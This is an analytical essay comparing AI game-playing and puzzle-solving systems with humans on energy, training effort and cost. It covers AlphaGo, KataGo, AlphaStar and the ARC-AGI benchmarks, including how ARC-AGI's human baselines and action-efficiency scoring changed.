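In October 2017, DeepMind published its own comparison of four AlphaGo versions. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives each version's thermal design power, which is roughly the most power the hardware will draw under sustained load. The figure is above 40,000 for the version that beat Fan Hui and about 10,000 for the one that beat Lee. The bars for the two later versions, Master and Zero, are barely visible. The chart doesn't name a unit, but *Doing more with more*, a set of slides from the chip maker Nvidia, treats the numbers as roughly equivalent to watts.

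The server ratings in Jouppi and colleagues give almost exactly the same totals. A server with eight GPUs is rated at 1,838 watts, and one with four TPUs is rated at 861. The 176 GPUs would fill 22 servers, and 22 × 1,838 = 40,436 watts. The 48 TPUs would fill 12, and 12 × 861 = 10,332 watts.

Servers rarely draw their full rating. When Jouppi and colleagues measured busy servers, the one with GPUs drew 991 watts and the one with TPUs drew 384. The next table uses both the ratings and these measurements:

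| Version | Opponent | Chips | Rated power | Power at measured load | Multiple of a 20 W brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 40.4 kW | 21.8 kW | 1,090–2,020 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 10.3 kW | 4.6 kW | 230–520 |
| AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 0.86 kW | 0.38 kW | 19–43 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Other programs, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 0.86 kW | 0.38 kW | 19–43 |

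These figures are estimates, because nobody has published power measurements from a match. Jouppi and colleagues included AlphaGo's neural network in their test programs, but a server's load could have been different in a match. The calculation may also leave out some CPUs. AlphaGo Lee still evaluated positions partly by playing fast games to the end, which the 2015 version did on CPUs. If it needed 1,202 CPU cores, as AlphaGo Fan did, the 12 TPU servers would have supplied only 432 of them. Another 22 ordinary servers, rated at 504 watts each, would have added about 11 kW, bringing AlphaGo Lee to about 21 kW, or nearly 1,100 times a brain's power consumption.

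The drop in consumption from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee came largely from better chips, while the next drop, to AlphaGo Master, came from better software. Okun reports that DeepMind's David Silver told a conference in China in May 2017 that Master used a tenth of the computation of AlphaGo Lee. Okun also reports that Master ran on one TPU, but Silver and colleagues say four, which fits better with "a tenth" because AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo also got much stronger over the same period.

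Even in 2015, most of AlphaGo's hardware contributed a fairly small part of its ability. Silver reports that the version with 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the one with eight. This is more than the marginal improvement that Scientific American described, but it took 22 times as many GPUs. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs added just 28 Elo points.

### How long it took to match a brain

About twelve years after a computer first beat a world chess champion in a match, a comparably strong program ran on less power than a brain uses. Estimates of Deep Blue's power use in 1997 vary widely. Mattheij estimates 900 watts for its 30 general-purpose processors but gives no figure for its 480 special chess chips. Malik quotes Roy's estimate of 15,000 watts. By these estimates, Deep Blue drew between 45 and 750 times as much power as Garry Kasparov's brain.

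If Roy's figure is right, Deep Blue drew about as much power as AlphaGo Lee but examined far more positions per second. Okun reports that AlphaGo Lee examined 100,000 positions a second and Deep Blue 100 million, while Mattheij gives 200 million for Deep Blue. On these figures, AlphaGo Lee used about 0.1 joules per position, roughly 700 to 1,400 times as much as Deep Blue, because running a large neural network takes much more computation than applying a simple scoring rule.

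ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that the program scored 9½ points out of 10 in a tournament there in August 2009. Its performance rating, an estimate of playing strength from this one event, was 2938. The program ran on an HTC Touch HD, a mobile phone with a 528-megahertz processor, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by HIARCS, which makes the program's chess engine. Neither source gives the phone's power use, but at 20 watts a phone battery of that period would have run down long before the end of a game.

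HIARCS points out that 2938 is higher than Kasparov's best rating. But ten games are weak evidence, and the opponents were not world champions. The Elo formula puts their average rating at about 2430, given a score of 95% and a performance rating of 2938. If Pocket Fritz had lost the game it drew, its performance rating would have been about 2810. The tournament showed that a phone could beat grandmasters, but it is less certain that it could have beaten the Kasparov of 1997.

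Go programs approached human power consumption much faster. AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online ten months after the Seoul match. It ran on a single machine rated at 43 times the power of a brain, or about nine times that of a whole body. In 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo also beat top professionals. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* says the program ran on one V100 GPU, which is rated at 300 watts according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). That is the power of 15 brains or three bodies, not counting the rest of the computer.

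A program can also offset its higher power draw by moving faster. In *Will AI ever beat humans at Go with energy parity?*, a member proposed giving AlphaGo one second per move and a professional 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. The member had estimated that AlphaGo drew at least 1,600 times as much power as a human body. At that minimum, the program would have used slightly less energy than its opponent.

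AlphaGo Zero needed far less time per move. In training it spent about 0.4 seconds on each, which takes 344 joules at 861 watts. A professional who has two hours for 120 moves can spend 60 seconds on each, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time. In Silver and colleagues' tests at 0.4 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. If it made those moves on the four-TPU machine it used in matches, Go programs had probably reached energy parity with professionals by October 2017, 19 months after the Seoul match.

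That is an inference from games between programs. Nobody seems to have published a match in which a Go program beat a top professional and its measured energy use stayed below the human's. ELF OpenGo didn't come close. It searched for 50 seconds per move, which takes 15,000 joules at 300 watts, and a brain would need twelve and a half minutes to use that much.

Later programs played better on the same chip. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) gave KataGo and ELF OpenGo 7.5 seconds per move each on a V100, and KataGo won 254 of 400 games. In 7.5 seconds the chip uses 2,250 joules, as much as a brain uses in just under two minutes.

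The evidence on how well Go programs play on phones is informal. A forum member recalled in 2017 that Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur, had said AlphaGo could already beat him running on a smartphone. Phones and Go programs have both improved much since then, so a phone would very likely beat any professional today, but there is still no measured match to confirm it.

### The energy it takes to learn

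Comparing the energy used in one match leaves out the energy both sides used to become good at the game. Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo. Over 33 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 5,800 kWh (0.02 kW × 8,760 hours × 33), and the whole body, at 100 watts, uses about 28,900 kWh. The first game in Seoul lasted roughly three and a half hours, during which Lee's brain used 0.07 kWh and AlphaGo used about 36 kWh at its rated power.

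DeepMind's paper doesn't give the energy that AlphaGo Zero's training consumed, but it contains enough information for a rough estimate. In a three-day training run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds on a machine with four TPUs, the total is:

4,900,000 × 200 × 0.4 seconds = 392 million seconds, or about 109,000 hours

At 0.861 kW, that comes to about 94,000 kWh. The 64 GPUs that adjusted the network would have added about one percent. For a second run, which lasted 40 days and 29 million games, the same method gives about 555,000 kWh. That run used a larger network, so the true figure may be higher.

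Wu gives the training time of several other programs. KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, ELF OpenGo for about two weeks on 2,000 of them, and AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years (the work of one TPU for 41 years). For AlphaGo Fan, Silver describes 29 days of training on 50 GPUs. The table converts all of this into energy at rated power and compares it with the lifetime consumption of Lee's brain:

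| Learner | Energy | Multiple of Lee's brain over 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 555,000 kWh | 96 |
| ELF OpenGo | 194,000 kWh | 34 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 94,000 kWh | 16 |
| AlphaZero, playing Go | 77,000 kWh | 13 |
| AlphaGo Fan, network training only | 8,000 kWh | 1.4 |
| Lee's brain | 5,800 kWh | 1 |
| KataGo, 19-day run | 3,700 kWh | 0.6 |

KataGo started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo using less energy than Lee's brain had used by the time of the match. The KataGo and ELF figures cover only the GPUs. If the rest of the equipment doubled KataGo's consumption, its training would have used 1.3 times as much energy as Lee's brain, but a quarter as much as his body. Wu adds that several people have used the same code to reach strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. A 300-watt GPU uses about 50 kWh in a week, as much as a brain uses in about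 105 days.

Lee's energy use and KataGo's are hard to compare fairly. Lee's brain did much more in 33 years than learn Go. If he had studied for eight hours a day for 25 years, his brain would have used about 1,460 kWh on Go, and KataGo's training would have used two and a half times as much. KataGo's total also leaves out the experiments that led to its design. In KataGo's favor, anyone can now copy the trained program without repeating the training, whereas each new professional has to start from the beginning.

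AlphaGo Fan's figure is misleadingly low because it omits the 30 million self-play games that DeepMind generated to train one of its networks. AlphaGo Fan also first learned from 160,000 games between strong human players. If each game lasted an hour, the players' brains used 160,000 × 2 × 0.02 kWh = 6,400 kWh, more than Lee's brain used in his lifetime. It is debatable whether that energy should count toward AlphaGo's total, but Lee also learned from other people's games.

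KataGo's advantage disappears if we count practice games instead of energy. It played 4.2 million games in its main run, which would take a person playing ten a day about 1,150 years. KataGo should mostly satisfy critics of AlphaGo's energy use, but not those who, like Chollet, count experience.

### Where KataGo's savings came from

By Wu's estimate, KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo did. To find out which changes mattered, he ran shorter training runs with one improvement removed at a time, and estimated how much longer KataGo would need to reach the same strength:

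| Improvement removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times as long |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific information and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varying how long the program searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Exploring unusual moves without learning to imitate the bad ones | 1.25 times |

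The first improvement gives the network more to learn from each game. In AlphaZero's method, the network learns only who won from a game of more than 200 moves. If a player lost because of a mistake in one corner, the network needs many games to learn that the corner caused the loss. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so it learns directly which part of the board it misjudged.

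KataGo's network learns to judge positions from the results of games, so it benefits from many quick games. But it learns to choose moves from the results of long searches, which slow each game down. To balance these needs, KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and learns to choose moves only from the thorough searches.

Together, the six improvements account for a factor of about 9. Wu suspects that their true combined effect is larger, because several were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also suspects that differences in engineering explain some of the rest. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for training a strong program with little computing, but warns that what saves computation in Go may not do so in chess.

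Some of KataGo's efficiency came from knowledge of Go that its developer built in. For example, the program receives information about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders during training, and did so surprisingly late. In Chollet's terms, KataGo needed less experience partly because it started with stronger priors. Someone who compared only training energy would wrongly attribute all of the savings to better learning.

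### Altman's comparison with raising a child

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in February 2026 while in India for an AI summit. Asked about AI's energy use, he said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, since a person needs about twenty years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to become smart. He added that human intelligence also depended on the evolution of everyone who came before. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

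At 100 watts, a person uses about 17,500 kWh in twenty years. That is nearly five times as much as KataGo's training used, so Altman's point holds for at least one superhuman system. It may not hold for large language models, whose training uses vastly more electricity than KataGo's did. If a model serves hundreds of millions of people, its training electricity per use can be very small, but whether it is lower than a person's share depends on how much people use the model before its successor replaces it.

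Critics objected to describing a childhood as if it were a training run. Parents don't feed children to get answers from them, and a person's life has value whether or not they learn a useful skill. Altman could accept this and still say that a comparison of energy use must count both sides the same way.

A more practical weakness of the remark is that people eat whether or not they use AI. A company that replaces a worker with a model doesn't save the energy that went into raising the worker, so someone planning power stations has to count the model's electricity as additional demand. Lifetime energy is relevant to whether a machine learns more efficiently than a person, but it doesn't help much in predicting how much more electricity the world will need.

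If the energy used in human evolution counts toward a human's total energy use, it should also count toward the total for AI systems that learn from people's work. AlphaGo Fan learned from games that people played, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

### Limits on speed

Some developers have limited their systems' speed, but not their energy use, to make contests with humans fairer. StarCraft and Dota 2 are played in real time, so a program that reacts or clicks much faster than a person may win without better plans. In Go, players take turns, so a faster machine gains only more time to search.

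OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, initially reacted in about 80 milliseconds. Before an exhibition match against strong players in August 2018, OpenAI raised the system's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to a human's. The company said it had seen no evidence that this changed how OpenAI Five played, and attributed the system's strength to teamwork more than reflexes.

Some players still thought the contest was unfair. OpenAI Five received the state of the game directly as numbers, including the positions and health of the characters it could see. A human has to find the same information on a screen, often while looking at something else. A 200-millisecond delay made the system's reaction time more like a person's, but the system still got the information more easily.

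DeepMind faced a similar dispute about AlphaStar. In its 2018 win over Grzegorz Komincz, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than Komincz. DeepMind had also capped it at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. But that allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and AlphaStar could use most of them within a second or two, at the decisive moment of a battle. Critics pointed out that its peak speed was well beyond what people can do accurately, and that human averages include many redundant clicks. That version could also see everything visible to its side at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

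DeepMind tightened the rules for a new version in 2019. AlphaStar had to use a camera, and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, a rate of 264 per minute. DeepMind consulted a professional player, Dario Wünsch, about the restrictions. Under these rules AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server, so it was well above the typical human but not above the best.

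Even under the stricter limits, AlphaStar had physical advantages over humans, since it never misclicked or got tired. Limiting clicking speed makes sense if the aim is to compare strategy, because a program that wins by clicking faster may have no better strategy than its opponent. Limiting power wouldn't serve that aim, since a program can click faster than any human on very little electricity.

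## The ARC-AGI puzzles: choosing the human and counting the effort

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is his definition of intelligence. The puzzles are meant to be easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has changed its rules on which people to compare the machines with and on whether to count what the machines spend.

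### o3 and the first puzzles

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be that all the coloured shapes fall to the bottom. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens. The cost is uncertain because the version of o3 that OpenAI later released was different. Early reports put it at roughly $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize now gives $4,560, based on the price of a related model, while *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates $20,000. A person cost about $5 a puzzle, so even by the lowest estimate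 o3 was about 600 times as expensive.

In a cheaper run, o3 worked through each puzzle only six times. It scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle and took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000 per run. The 87.5% run cost far too much to qualify. ARC Prize began to require a cost figure with every result.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on ordinary people. It tested 946 crowdworkers on puzzles from a public set of 400. They solved 64.2% on average with three attempts at each puzzle, and 60.2% within two attempts. ARC Prize allows machines two answers, so the 60.2% is the fairest comparison for o3, which scored 91.5% on the same 400 puzzles. The human average is somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the workers dropped out, but it is far below o3's score.

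So o3 was superhuman at these puzzles by the typical-human standard but not by the best-human standard, since the two people who first tested the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Of the crowdworkers, who each received five puzzles, about a third solved every puzzle they tried and one in six solved none.

### A human panel that scored 100%

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed a "Human Panel" at 98% on the first version and 100% on the second. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that these scores aren't comparable, because the 98% is one person's score, while the 100% means only that at least two people solved each puzzle.

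Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved some or all of it within two attempts. A panel will always get 100% on puzzles chosen this way, even if no member could solve them all. Suppose ten people each have a 50% chance of solving each puzzle. The chance that at least two solve it is 1 - 11/1,024, or about 99%, so nearly every puzzle would pass, though each person would average 50%.

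The LessWrong post estimates that the real average human score is 53% or lower on the 120 puzzles ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of their attempts, averaged by puzzle, but the post argues that this figure includes many easier training puzzles.

The average may be low because some puzzles have several reasonable answers, or because some very hard puzzles got in by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will. Ambiguous puzzles would limit machines too, and the post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. But GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes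 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, so it is unlikely that many of the puzzles are ambiguous.

The 53% may underestimate what people can do. Testers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle a tester looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping lowered the average.

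A middling result looks different against a human baseline of 53% than against one of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is about level with the average tester but 47 points behind the human score on the leaderboard. It was also cheaper than the testers, at $1.90 a puzzle. They earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee for turning up.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

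The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists data, time, computing and risk as resources that a definition of efficiency could include, but uses a single measure, action efficiency, to stand for all of them. An earlier competition, held in 2025 on six preview games, showed why counting actions might be useful. The winning program took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It mostly tried things at random and learned which actions changed the screen. A test that counted only completed levels would have hidden how many actions this took.

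ARC Prize currently scores a system as follows:

1. Count the actions, a, that the system takes to complete a level. Each key press or click that the game receives is an action. Reasoning and the use of other software don't count.
2. Divide the human baseline for that level, h, by a.
3. Square the result.
4. Reduce any level score above 115% to 115%. A level the system doesn't complete scores 0.
5. Average the level scores for each game, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.
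6. Average the games.

For a completed level, the score is:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, the second system would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15 and the first four levels account for 10 of that, so a system that completes only those four can score at most 66.7%, however few moves it makes.

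To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that uses five times the baseline on a level. Completing the level at that point would earn only 4%, so the technical report treats the effect on scores as negligible. But players must complete the levels in order, so a system stopped early also cannot attempt the later levels, which count for more.

### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among about ten first-time players, and no level score could exceed 100%. ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that the two figures measured different things. The human figure was the share of games that at least one person had finished, while the AI figure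 was based on how many actions the AI took compared with a near-best player.

One critic on the social network X estimated that the median tester might have scored roughly 27%, or 0.6 × (1/1.5)², if that tester completed 60% of the levels and needed 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. Chollet replied that the testers were members of the public, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and that most people reading the criticism would easily beat the second-best player. Others defended the high bar by comparing it with chess, where people cared about Kasparov's defeat but not the many earlier defeats of ordinary players.

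In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on level scores to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change. In at least one level, an early choice that nobody could have known to avoid could rule out the lowest number of moves, so one lucky tester could set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level and easily beat it on all the others would still score less than 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

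The change can make a very large difference to a single level. Imagine a level that the second-best human completes in 10 actions, the median human in 20 and an AI system in 15:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 10 | 20 |
| Baseline divided by the AI's 15 actions | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Squared | 44% | 178% |
| Level score after the cap | 44% | 115% |

With the same moves, the system looks less than half as good as a human under the old rule and better than a human under the new one. The median player would have scored 25% under the old rule.

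ARC Prize says the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The effect can be small partly because the median and the second-best result are sometimes the same. They match when only three people complete a level, and also when only two do, because ARC Prize then uses the slower of the two. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, which has the most weight.

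momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that the new scoring rule guarantees high scores for humans, punishes systems that fall slightly short and makes superhuman performance impossible to measure. The last complaint is fair, because a system that needs half as many actions as the baseline on every level gets the same 100% as one that needs a tenth as many. momom2 also describes the score as close to a test of whether a system matches the best human, but that is no longer accurate because the baseline is now a median.

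### The players who never finished

The new baseline still doesn't represent the typical tester, because the median for each level covers only the people who completed it, as *VISTA* (2026) also explains. It excludes the people who got stuck, who were presumably worse at the game on average.

ARC Prize claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, but many people got stuck. In its data on the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The technical report describes the private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, as significantly harder.

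If ten people try a level and five complete it, the median of those five is the third-best player of the ten. A system that matches this player beats seven of the testers. Scoring 100% is therefore harder than beating the average person, though ARC Prize calls the baseline "more typical human play". The average human would score between 40% and 80%, by momom2's rough estimate from the published graphs.

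As with ARC-AGI-2, some of the failures may reflect a lack of patience. Players had about 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the next two records, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results. Mowshowitz quotes the November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

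| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, as GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning setting at "none".

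TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complains that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different setups. The comparison should have been 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The adapted setup may be fairer for comparing AI with people, though, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago without writing it down. ARC Prize now reports results for both setups, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard one.

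ARC Prize analysed Astra's moves in an adapted run that scored 98.6%. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines, even once machines could finish the games. It now says that Astra has surpassed human parity by this measure, but it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

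This makes Astra better than the median finisher, and so better than the typical tester, but it doesn't show that Astra beats every human. In the invented level above, 51.7% fewer actions than the median would be about 10, which only equals the second-best player. To apply the best-human standard, ARC Prize would have to compare Astra with the lowest human action count on each level, and then look for people better than the ten or so it tested.

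The testers also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and clicking on something to see what happened took only about a second. Astra could reason for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. A person who knew that only moves counted would probably stop and think more often.

Action counts also start at the first move, so they leave out everything a system learned in training. The technical report suggests that companies' models have probably already trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's code for turning numbers into colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. ARC Prize tries to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games very different from the public ones. Still,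 action efficiency measures only the experience a system gets in the game itself, while Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge.

### Fewer moves, more money

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". But the cost doesn't affect the score, so a system can reach 100% no matter how much it spends.

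Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The official test set contains 55 games, as both the technical report and *Schema* (2026) state, so the cost per game was:

$18,817/55 = $342

The human testers received $115 for a session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the energy a tester's brain uses. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.067 cents per game.

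| | Cost per game | Astra's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% run | $342 | 1 |
| Human, per game attempted | $12.78 | 27 |
| Human, per game completed | about $35 | 10 |
| Electricity equivalent of a brain | $0.00067 | about 510,000 |

The third row includes the fees paid to people who failed. If 42% of attempts succeed, as in the public games, each completed game costs $12.78/0.42 in fees plus the $5 bonus. The private games are harder, so the true cost is probably higher and Astra's disadvantage somewhat smaller.

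The multiple in the last row is misleading as a comparison of energy use, because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff. ARC Prize doesn't report how much electricity Astra used. If electricity made up 1% of the price, it would cost $3.42 per game. That buys about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly 5,000 times what the brain uses. Astra would use as little energy as the brain only if electricity made up about $2 of every $1 million of its price, so it almost certainly used far more energy than a person.

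Astra therefore uses fewer actions than the human baseline, but it costs more and uses more energy than people do. It would meet the standard that a superhuman system should learn a new game in fewer moves than a person needs. It would fail Mattheij's test of equal energy, and an employer would save money by hiring people to complete the games.

The cost gap could close fairly soon. A 27-fold gap would close in about 15 months if prices fell thirteenfold a year, the rate Roodman measured on other tests, or in about two and a half years if they fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect. On the older puzzles, it has already closed. By July 2026, about a year and a half after o3 scored 87.5%, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a cost per task that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.
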